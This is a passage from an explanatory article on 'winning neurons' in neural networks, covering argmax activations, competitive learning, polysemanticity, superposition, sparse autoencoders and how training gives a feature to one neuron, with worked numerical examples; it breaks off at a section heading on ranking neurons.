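# Winning neurons in neural networks: finding the most active unit in a layer, describing its feature and testing the description

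## What a winning neuron is

A winning neuron is the unit in one layer of an artificial neural network that responds most strongly to a given input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, look for it because a layer can produce thousands of numbers for a single photograph or word, and the largest is an obvious place to start. The phrase can also mean the unit that suppresses the others in a network with built-in competition, or the unit that comes to represent a particular feature during training. These uses are easy to confuse, but an example with a very small layer is enough to show how they differ.

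### One layer, six photographs

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, and a neuron is one position in the output list. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a layer of three neurons that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each incoming number by the corresponding weight, adds up the products to get 0.67, and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, still 0.67, is the neuron's activation. The third neuron's sum is negative, so its activation is 0. The second neuron is the winning neuron because its activation, 1.57, is the highest in the layer.

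In symbols, if aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, then

winner(x) = argmaxᵢ aᵢ(x),

that is, the i for which aᵢ(x) is largest. One input reveals little about a neuron, though, so here are made-up activations for another layer, with four neurons and six photographs:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 2 |
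| Airplane in flight | 0.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Ski slope | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Snowy street | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Red car | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Grey wall | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3 |

Neuron 4 responds to the two photographs with snow and to hardly anything else. Snow is therefore a feature, which is a property of the input that a neuron responds to.

In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit applies the same weights at every position of the image and outputs a map of numbers, called a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in that map. Here, "neuron" means the whole channel, so ranking neurons requires first reducing each map to one number, such as its maximum or mean.

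### Three uses of the phrase

In an ordinary trained network, the winner is picked by the analyst, who runs a photograph through the network and finds the largest activation in the layer. The network itself singles out no neuron and passes all four activations to the next layer. On the dog photograph, neuron 3 passes on its 3.3 and neuron 2 passes on its 6.0. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) also uses "winner neuron" for neurons picked after the network has run, in this case VGG16, a public image classifier. Its method works down through the layers and draws each next winner at random from the neurons that feed the current one, rather than always taking the argmax. The odds depend on each neuron's response and the weight of its connection.

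Other networks build competition into their layers. *DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) groups the units of a layer into blocks. Each unit computes its weighted sum, a softmax function turns the sums within a block into probabilities, and the network uses these to draw one winner at random. The winner passes on its sum and the others pass on zero, so half the layer is active on any input if each block has two units, and a quarter if each has four. The unit with the largest sum is the most likely to win, whereas in the older, deterministic version it always wins. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes a milder form of competition, in which an extra layer lets the strongest neuron amplify its own response and inhibit the others.

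If the four neurons in the table formed one deterministic block, neuron 3 would become inactive on the first four photographs and stay active on the red car and the grey wall. Someone describing the neuron from the inputs that activate it would then give quite a different description, even if its weights were the same. Such a layer would also learn different weights, which could change the description further.

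In discussions of training, the winner is the neuron that comes to represent a feature more than any other neuron does. This happens over many weight updates and depends partly on chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that random initial weights can assign several features to the same neuron and that training then strengthens the overlap. Neuron 4 has won snow in this sense. Neuron 1 seems to have won red cars, although it doesn't have the highest activation on any of the six photographs.

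### Along the row and down the column

Comparing the numbers in a photograph's row shows which neuron wins on it, and comparing the numbers in a neuron's column shows which photographs it responds to. People often treat one of these results as if it were the other, and the table shows that this can lead to serious errors.

Neuron 3 wins on the grey wall with an activation of 2.4, its lowest value in the table. Its top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest, are the airplane and the dog, but neuron 2 is more active on both. Neuron 3 responds to every input, and slightly less to walls. It wins on the wall because no other neuron responds much, so its win there is not evidence that it detects walls. Neuron 1 is the only neuron with any specific response to the red car, but a search for winners would never find it.

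Neurons like these exist in practice. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) ranked images by each neuron's activation relative to that neuron's maximum. Some neurons activated for almost all the images and others for a small subset.

The term "winner-take-all" can refer to different comparisons. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, train a network in which each hidden unit keeps only the top k percent of its own activations across a batch of training images and sets the rest to zero. This compares activations down a column, across images for one neuron. Their convolutional version first keeps only the largest activation in each channel's map for each image. With a batch of 100 images, each channel then has 100 remaining activations and keeps the largest k percent of those. Makhzani and Frey value this rule because every channel gets an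 update from every batch, which prevents "dead" filters that never learn. In the small layer, a column rule that kept each neuron's largest activation would keep neuron 1's activation for the red car, while a row rule that kept only the largest activation for each photograph would set neuron 1 to zero on all six.

### Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, as neuron 4 does, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, as neuron 2 does with dogs and airplanes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report that some neurons in the models they studied, such as curve detectors in an image classifier, map cleanly to features, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

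How common polysemantic neurons are depends on how one counts them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30 percent most active neurons in the language model GPT-2 for each class of a dataset and treated a neuron as polysemantic if it made the list for more than one class. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with two classes, the lists overlapped by more than 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for two random lists of this size. But a neuron like number 3, which is active for every input, would make both lists without responding to two concepts, and so would one that responds to the language of film reviews in general. The overlap is good evidence that a high rank doesn't make a neuron specific to one class, but it probably overstates how many neurons are polysemantic.

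*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate an apparently polysemantic neuron may share a word form. For example, a neuron that fires on river banks and savings banks seems to represent two concepts, but it may simply respond to the string "bank".

### Directions and superposition

The small layer's activations on one photograph are four numbers, which give a point in a four-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Elhage and colleagues think of features as directions, with a single neuron as the special case in which the direction lies along an axis. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present to degree fᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum over all features, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + ….

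That sum can include more features than the layer has neurons. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five artificial features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

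Sparsity helps because overlapping features do harm only when they occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work this out for two features, each either 0 or 1, stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and the decoder misses both. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the decoder accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. This share is 0.99 at p = 0.01 but only 0.57 at p = 0.3. A linear decoder, without the ReLU, accounts for at most half of the variance.

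Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons inevitable, since the features outnumber the neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back recovers both features completely. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and one decoder can recover the features. The chance overlaps that Lecomte et al. describe can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when a layer has more neurons than features. So neuron 2 alone doesn't prove that its layer has too few neurons for its features.

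### Why the neuron axes are special

If features are directions, it isn't obvious why anyone should look at the neuron axes. For some parts of a network, there is no reason to. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If you apply any invertible linear map to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before, but with different axes.

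An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which rules out most such changes. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that the only invertible linear maps that can be moved from before a ReLU to after it without changing the result are reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and reserve the word "neuron" for them.

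A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. The experimental evidence for this effect is fairly good. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the basis in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and found that fewer units matched a human concept afterwards. Rotation did not cause this drop in two networks that had no activation function at the point tested. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the cause more directly by applying the nonlinearity along directions other than the neuron axes, and the activations aligned with the new directions. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and uses activation functions that treat all rotations alike. In a network built only from such parts, which neuron wins would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

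Rescaling a neuron can change which neuron wins without changing the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying neuron 1's incoming weights and bias by four and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves that function unchanged, but it raises neuron 1's activation on the red car to 6.0, which makes it the winner. The network determines the axes, but their relative scale is partly a convention, so the winner under raw activations depends partly on that convention.

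### MLP layers, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most work on neurons in language models concerns multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Its neurons are the units between the two matrices. Many recent models use a gated variant, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through the nonlinearity.

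A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version in which an encoder computes ReLU(W(x − b) + c) from the activations x, a selection step sets all but the largest values to zero, and a decoder multiplies the remaining values by a second matrix and adds b back. Each SAE unit therefore represents one direction in the original layer.

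A transcoder has the same sparse architecture as an SAE, but researchers train it to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input so that it can stand in for the layer's computation. An SAE only reconstructs the activations it is given.

The selection step in an SAE also picks winners, and here too the result depends on the rule. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the largest kB values across a batch of B inputs. Applied to the table with k = 1, that rule keeps the six largest of the 24 numbers. Two come from each of neurons 2, 3 and 4, and none come from the red car or the grey wall.

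### What a finished characterisation contains

Characterising a winning neuron means stating the ranking rule under which it wins, describing what it responds to, scoring that description on new inputs, checking that people can use the description, and measuring the neuron's effect on the network's output.

The rescaling of neuron 1 shows why the rule has to come first. A description then has to be tested, because more than one can fit the same activations. Both "snow" and "large white areas" fit the two high values in neuron 4's column. A photograph of a white bedsheet would distinguish them, so the score has to come from inputs that weren't used to write the description. People also need to test the description, because it can score well in an automatic test and still not help a reader pick out the photographs on which the neuron fires.

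Passing both tests does not show that the neuron matters to the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a network might not use a feature that words describe well, so claims about use must be tested with an intervention. Feucht and Bau describe an intervention on a scene classifier in which setting a single "snow" unit to zero cut the accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent.

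## How a neuron comes to win, and what it learns

The activations of a trained layer show that neuron 4 responds to snow, but they don't explain how training led neuron 4, rather than neuron 1, to do so. This process is easiest to follow in a layer where only one neuron learns from each input, because the updates can be worked out by hand. Ordinary gradient training has no such rule, but a single neuron can still come to represent a feature on its own.

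### Competitive learning

Competitive learning is a family of training rules in which neurons compete for each input and only the winner changes its weights. It needs no labels. David Rumelhart and David Zipser published a well-known version in 1985. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing maps use the same idea and call the winner the "best-matching unit". Each neuron has a weight vector w with as many entries as the input x. The rule moves the winner's weights a fraction η, the learning rate, of the way towards the input:

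w ← w + η(x − w).

Suppose two neurons have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input is (0.8, 0.6) and η is 0.1. The weighted sums are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first neuron wins. Its weights change by 0.1 × (−0.2, 0.6) and become (0.98, 0.06), while the second neuron's weights don't change. If the same input comes again, the first neuron's sum is 0.82, and its lead grows from 0.20 to 0.22.

Over many updates, the winner's weights become an average of the inputs it has won. If x̄ is the mean of those inputs, the average update is η(x̄ − w), which is zero only when w equals x̄. The starting weights fade quickly, and after 50 wins at η = 0.1 only 0.9⁵⁰ of them, or about half a percent, remains. With a fixed η, the weights keep jittering around the mean because each new input pulls them a little. If η is 1/t at the neuron's t-th win, w is exactly the mean of all the inputs the neuron has won so far.

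The inputs a neuron wins change as the weights move. The layer settles once every neuron's weights are the mean of the inputs it wins. If the winner is the neuron whose weights are nearest the input, this is the same condition under which k-means, a standard clustering method, stops.

This makes a competitive layer unusually easy to interpret, since a neuron's weights show its typical input. However, competition guarantees only that each input has one winner, so the same neuron may win inputs with different features. If a layer has two neurons and the data fall into three clusters, at least one neuron has to cover inputs from more than one cluster. Its weights may then not resemble any actual input. For example, a neuron that wins two equally common clusters centred on (1, 0) and (0, 1) ends up with weights of (0.5, 0.5), which resemble neither cluster.

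The choice of winner also depends on how the layer measures a match. Some versions take the largest weighted sum and others the smallest distance between x and w. The two are related by

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖²,

so they pick the same winner if all weight vectors have the same length. Otherwise they can disagree badly. On the input (0.4, 0.9), a neuron with the weights (3, 0) has a sum of 1.2 and beats a neuron with the weights (0, 1), whose sum is 0.9, although the second neuron's weights are far closer to the input. Competitive learning therefore usually limits the size of each neuron's weights. In Rumelhart and Zipser's version, the weights of each neuron always add up to 1, so the winner can strengthen one connection only by weakening others.

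### Neurons that never win

A neuron that never wins doesn't learn. Suppose the example has a third neuron with the weights (−1, 0), and no input has negative entries. The third neuron's sum is never above zero, and one of the other two has a larger sum on every input that isn't all zeros. The third neuron's weights don't change, however long training lasts.

There are several common remedies for neurons that never win. One is to set the starting weights to randomly chosen inputs, so that every neuron starts close to some of the data. Another is to let the losers learn too, at a much lower rate than the winner, so that an idle neuron drifts towards the data until it starts to win. A third is to give each neuron a handicap that grows with its share of wins, so that other neurons win more often. Kohonen's maps arrange the neurons on a grid and update the winner's neighbours along with the winner.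 This also makes neighbouring neurons learn similar features, so a neuron's position on the map indicates what kind of feature it has learned.

These remedies affect how a neuron's weights can be interpreted. An idle neuron that has drifted towards the data without winning has weights close to the average of the whole dataset. Someone who took those weights as the neuron's feature would describe inputs it never won.

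### Competition built into later networks

Networks trained with gradient descent can include competition within a layer, a design called local winner-take-all. Panousis and Chatzis, for example, use blocks of units that compete with each other. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) describes the original hard version, in which the unit with the largest weighted sum in a block outputs 1 and the others output 0. In later versions, the winner outputs its weighted sum, so the output reflects how strongly it responded.

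*Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) puts two more familiar designs in the same family. Maxout outputs the largest sum in a block, which amounts to a winner-take-all block whose units share their outgoing weights. ReLU is a looser case, because each unit competes with zero and any number of units can stay active. Here is what the different rules do with a block of two units:

| Rule | Sums 2.0 and 1.5 | Sums −0.5 and −1.0 |
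|---|---|---|
| Hard local winner-take-all | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Local winner-take-all that passes on the sum | 2.0 and 0 | −0.5 and 0 |
| Maxout | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| ReLU | 2.0 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 |
| SoLU | 1.24 and 0.57 | −0.31 and −0.38 |

In local winner-take-all, maxout and ReLU networks, the error signal during training reaches only the units that were active, so each input trains only part of the network, as in competitive learning. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* describes such a network as many overlapping linear subnetworks, with different examples using different subnetworks. Ten blocks of two units allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of winners.

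The winner learns something different, though, because competitive learning moves its weights towards the input, while gradient descent moves them in whatever direction reduces the network's error. In a network trained by gradient descent, a winning unit's weights need not look like its typical input, so describing the unit requires looking at its activations. Maxout adds a complication because the next layer receives only the largest sum, with no indication of which unit produced it.

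A top-k activation treats the whole layer as one block and keeps only the k largest values. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and kept 64 of 2,048 units for each token. For comparison, Yang trained others with a penalty on activations instead of a fixed limit on the number of active units. About 1,000 of their 2,048 units stayed active, even when the penalty was twenty times larger. In one top-k run, however, only 1,843 of the 2,048 units were active at all.

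*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed SoLU, a soft form of competition between neurons in language models. SoLU multiplies each neuron's sum by its softmax value, calculated over all the sums in the layer. Sums of 6 and 1 become 5.96 and 0.007, so a sum far below the largest is reduced almost to zero, while two close sums, like those in the table, both remain well above zero. Raters who didn't know which model each neuron came from quickly found a clear pattern in about 60 percent of neurons with SoLU, up from about 35 percent without it, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

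These ratings probably overstate how interpretable the layer is as a whole. SoLU hurt the models' performance until Elhage and colleagues added a normalisation step that rescales the layer's outputs after SoLU. That step can enlarge small activations again, so features spread thinly over many neurons may still reach the later layers. Elhage and colleagues warn that SoLU may make some features easier to read while hiding others. Raters who judge a neuron by its strongest activations would be unlikely to notice the hidden ones.

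### How gradient training gives a feature to one neuron

Lecomte et al. show how one neuron can take over a feature without any built-in competition. They use a small autoencoder with n features and m hidden neurons. Each input x has n entries, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. The hidden neurons compute Wᵀx, and the output is ReLU(WWᵀx). The network is trained to reproduce x. Row i of W, written Wᵢ, contains feature i's weight on each of the m neurons, so when feature i is present, neuron k's activation is Wᵢₖ.

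The loss for feature i has three parts:

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁.

The first part is small when the output for feature i is close to 1, and the second is small when the outputs for all other features are close to 0. The third is an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions where most weights are zero.

Leave out the second part for now. Gradient descent then changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

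(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ,

after absorbing a constant factor into λ and the time scale. Lecomte et al. call the first term the feature benefit. It is proportional to the weight, so a weight that is twice as large gets twice the push. The penalty is the same for every weight. The two balance at

θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

Weights above θ grow and weights below it shrink. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on three neurons, with λ = 0.1. The squared length is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.35, so θ is 0.1/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.154. The first two weights grow at rates of 0.225 and 0.095, and the third shrinks at a rate of 0.035.

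At this point two neurons are still gaining. But as they grow, ‖Wᵢ‖² gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises. Taking steps of size 1, which is crude but easy to check, and stopping any weight that reaches zero gives the following:

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.395 | 0.065 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.322 | 0 | 0.814 |
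| 9 | 0.946 | 0 | 0 | 0.952 |

Neuron 2 lost even though it started above the threshold. Neuron 1 settles at about 0.946, slightly below 1 because the penalty still pushes it down.

The largest starting weight won because it kept its lead throughout training. If you subtract one weight's rate of change from another's, the penalty cancels, and the gap between them grows at (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) times its current size. As long as ‖Wᵢ‖² is below 1, the gap widens and the weights never change places, so random initialization determines the winner here.

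Lecomte et al. also work out how long this takes. The length of Wᵢ changes slowly compared with the individual weights, so the feature benefit and the penalty nearly balance for the row as a whole. The number of nonzero weights therefore falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, until one is left at about t = 1/λ. If the unknown constants are close to 1, then with λ = 10⁻⁵, one of the values they simulated, about 100 neurons would still share the feature at t = 10⁴ and one would remain at t = 10⁵. If training stops early, a feature might therefore be spread over many neurons when longer training would have left it on one.

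The L1 penalty also gives this model its privileged basis, since the hidden layer has no nonlinearity to provide one.

### How one neuron wins two features

Each feature goes through this process separately, so two features can have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. Lecomte et al. call the result incidental polysemanticity, because it depends on the random start and the network can reach a low loss without it. The second part of the loss, which penalises interference between features, determines what happens next.

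If two features have weights of the same sign on a neuron, they interfere. Suppose dogs have a weight of 0.6 on a neuron and airplanes 0.5, and the two features share no other neuron. Interference reduces the dog weight at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15 and the airplane weight at 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. The smaller weight shrinks faster, and the neuron ends up representing the feature with the larger weight, dogs.

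If the signs are opposite, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, the output ReLU turns it into zero, and the loss doesn't change. The neuron can then represent dogs as +1 and airplanes as −1, and both outputs are still right. Even if the layer has hundreds of unused neurons, no gradient pushes either feature towards them.

The expected number of such neurons follows from a short count. The chance that two given features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the colliding pairs have opposite signs. This gives

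n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m.

With 256 features and 256 neurons, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about 64. With 4,096 neurons, sixteen for every feature, it is still about 4, and it only falls to one with 16,384 neurons. Superposition is no longer needed once a layer has as many neurons as features, but incidental polysemanticity only declines in inverse proportion to the number of neurons.

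Lecomte et al. tested this by training the model with n = 256 features and m between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons scaled as n²/m, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate. Nearly all the final weights were close to 0, 1 or −1, so the features had settled on single neurons. The formula counts pairs, so three features on one neuron count as three collisions, but such cases are rare when m is much larger than n.

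Neuron 2 in the small layer has high activations for both dogs and airplanes, but a polysemantic neuron in this model has a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for the other. If the positive feature were dogs, the neuron's top-activating examples would all show dogs, and a researcher who looked only at those would call it monosemantic. A ReLU on the hidden layer would remove the negative activation, so the result doesn't directly apply to the MLP neurons of a language model. Lecomte et al. regard their model as representative of a more general process, which seems plausible, but the count of n²/4m is specific to this setup.

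### The objection that real features co-occur

In the toy model, no input contains two features. One reader objected that the result probably depends heavily on this. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, and perhaps disappear, if each feature were present independently with some reasonable probability.

With dogs at +1 and airplanes at −1, the neuron is another example of the code h = f₁ − f₂. When both features appear together, they cancel and both are missed, giving a squared error of 2. Two separate neurons would avoid this error. The more often the features appear together, the more separate neurons would help.

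Lecomte et al. replied that the assumption is still fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely appear together. They expected the winner-take-all process to dominate most of the time, and agreed that someone should measure how the result depends on how often features appear together.

The model also gives a reason to think that a collision could survive some co-occurrence. Suppose a small part ε of the dog feature moves to a free neuron. On inputs with both features, the squared error falls from 2 to about 2 − 2ε², while the L1 penalty rises by λε. For small ε, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so gradient descent pushes the weight back to zero. This argument applies only once the collision has formed. Earlier in training, when both features still have weights on many neurons, co-occurrence might push them onto different neurons. The objection is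 therefore a good one, and only the experiment that Lecomte et al. left open could settle it.

In sparse autoencoders, co-occurrence appears to have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that units become polysemantic because features often appear together, even if the features are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present in half of all inputs appear together in a quarter of them. An SAE has to reconstruct its input with few active units, and a unit that covers both features saves one whenever they appear together. In the model of Lecomte et al., two features can share a neuron with little penalty because they never appear together. So whether co-occurrence makes polysemantic units more or less common depends on the training objective.

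The objective can determine whether a feature has a single winner. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. Four errors of 0.5 add as much to the loss as one error of 1 under squared error, but only a quarter as much under the fourth power, so dropping features is no longer worthwhile. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found strong evidence that the network uses these shared codes. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network's top output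 switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

### Frequencies competing inside a neuron

Lecomte et al. modeled neurons competing for a feature. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied features competing for a neuron, using networks that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by p, as on a clock with p hours. Their main experiments use p = 23 and a single hidden layer of 512 neurons.

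After training, each neuron's input weights for the numbers on the clock follow a cosine wave, and so do its output weights. With p = 23 there are eleven possible frequencies, and each neuron ends up with one. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all eleven. To see how one of them wins, He and colleagues used small starting weights and a quadratic activation, which squares the neuron's weighted sum and is easier to analyse than ReLU. They described each frequency within a neuron by the size α of its input wave, the size β of its output wave and a misalignment D, which is zero when the phase of the output wave is exactly twice that of the input wave. While the weights are small, the sizes grow approximately as

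dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D.

Neither equation contains any other frequency, so the eleven frequencies change independently, and the one that grows fastest wins. Larger waves grow faster, and so do better aligned ones. If D is more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the wave shrinks until its phases have turned enough that D falls below 90 degrees.

A small head start is enough for one frequency to pull far ahead of another. In the special case where D = 0 and α = √2 β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², whose solution is β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t). If two frequencies start at β₀ = 0.02 and 0.01, then when 2pt = 45 the first is at 0.2 and the second at about 0.018, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 11.

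In the experiments, the winning frequency typically started with a comparatively large size and a small misalignment. The proof covers only networks with a quadratic activation and small, equal starting sizes for all frequencies, and it shows that the frequency with the smallest misalignment then wins with high probability. In ReLU networks, even a neuron that starts with a single frequency picks up small amounts at multiples of it. The training push on the third multiple is about a ninth of the push on the main frequency, so describing the neuron by one frequency is a good approximation but not exact.

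Most of these experiments used every possible pair of numbers for training. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights, the network first memorised the training pairs. At that stage each neuron had a leading frequency and noticeable traces of other frequencies. Weight decay then removed those traces, and accuracy on the held-back pairs rose. The early competition had therefore determined each neuron's leading frequency, but the neuron became specific to that frequency only much later.

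A group of neurons represents each frequency, with no single winner. The network has 512 neurons for eleven frequencies, an average of about 47 each, and the neurons that share a frequency have similar sizes and evenly spread phases. A single neuron's output includes large errors, which cancel only when the network adds up the whole group. The most active neuron on a given pair of numbers can therefore have a clear feature and still be a poor guide to the network's answer.

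### Ranking SAE units after 5 percent of training

The modular addition results come from a task with a known solution. Yang looked for early winners in sparse autoencoders trained on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose own weights stayed fixed. For each autoencoder unit, Yang took the 100 tokens on which it was most active and calculated its part-of-speech purity, the share of those tokens with the most common part of speech, such as noun or verb. A unit with 90 nouns in its top 100 has a purity of 0.9.

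Yang ranked the units by their purity at training step 1,000 of 20,000. The top tenth ended training with an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47. The average over all active units is a more useful baseline than the 0.22 expected from random tokens, which almost any trained unit exceeds. That average was 0.58 in the one run for which Yang gives it, so the units ranked highest early on ended roughly 0.24 above it.

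The correlation between a unit's early and final purity shows how the ranking developed:

| Step | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.41 is useful for picking out promising units, but it leaves most of the final ranking unexplained. Yang calls the process a lottery and says it isn't complete at 5 percent. The lack of a correlation at step 46 doesn't prove that the starting weights are irrelevant, because they may influence the outcome in a way that doesn't show up in part-of-speech purity so early.

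Yang ruled out some simple explanations. One was that units responding to a single very common word, such as "the", would have high purity throughout, but the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.51 in all five groups of units sorted by word frequency. A unit's early concentration of activity didn't predict high final purity. The effect also appeared in SAEs with 256 to 8,192 units, and in those trained with a penalty instead of top-k.

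The word "winner" overstates the result, which shows only that pure units tend to stay pure. A unit that starts out favouring nouns could in principle end up favouring verbs. Purity also misses every feature that cuts across parts of speech, so a unit that responds to anything about snow, including "snowy", "ski" and "melted", would score badly. All the evidence comes from SAE units trained on one layer of one small model, so we can infer little from it about when the neurons of a language model acquire their features.

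### Winning tickets in small logic networks

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can learn the task about as well on their own. To find one, researchers train the full network, select the most important weights, reset them to their starting values and train again with all other weights fixed at zero. The winner here is a set of weights spread over many neurons. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) asked what such a set preserves.

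Bebchuk and Shavit's networks, most with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, learn logical formulas that are true if at least one clause is true. A clause is true if all four of its variables are true. Because the task is simple, the features are visible in the weights. A neuron that gives evidence for a clause has positive weights for all four of its variables. A neuron that gives evidence against the formula has one positive and three negative weights. The researchers call these sign patterns codes and measure how far each neuron is from a code by counting the weights that have the wrong sign or are too weak.

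In one comparison, winning tickets and random subnetworks each kept 256 of the 512 first-layer weights. The tickets reached an accuracy of 0.767, close to the full network's 0.771, while the random subnetworks reached 0.736. Before retraining, both had the same overall share of near-codes (patterns with at most one wrong sign), 37 percent. But in the places that later held a finished code, the share of near-codes at the start was 69 percent in the tickets and 55 percent in the random subnetworks.

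The selection of the weights uses the result of the first training run, so this doesn't prove that luck at initialization decides everything. Removing half of a neuron's weights also changes its pattern for every clause at once. Before any weights were removed, the corresponding share was 59 percent, so part of the tickets' head start comes from the selection.

Starting close to a code wasn't enough to win, either. Some near-codes disappeared during training, especially on neurons that already had several other candidates. Too many codes on one neuron interfere with each other, so a promising pattern on a crowded neuron can lose to a less promising one on another neuron. In the results of Lecomte et al. and of He and colleagues, the starting weights of a single feature or a single neuron largely predict the winner. Here the prediction also depends on which other codes are developing on the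 same neuron.

Retraining often moved a code to a different neuron. In one example, a neuron was about to hold four codes, and training moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. Across the experiments, only about 53 percent of the full network's codes returned to the same neurons in the retrained tickets, even though the remaining weights started from the same values. More of the codes reappeared if a match on any neuron counted. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of codes but does not determine which neuron carries each one. They claim this only for small networks that compute logical formulas. If it holds more widely, a description of neuron 4 applies only to one trained copy of a network, and anyone who retrains that network has to look for the snow neuron again.

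## Finding the winner in a layer

The phrase "the most active neuron" is ambiguous, even in a single trained copy of a network, unless you specify the layer, the point in the layer where you read the values, the token or image position, the dataset and the ranking rule. Changing any of these can change the winner.

### What to fix before ranking

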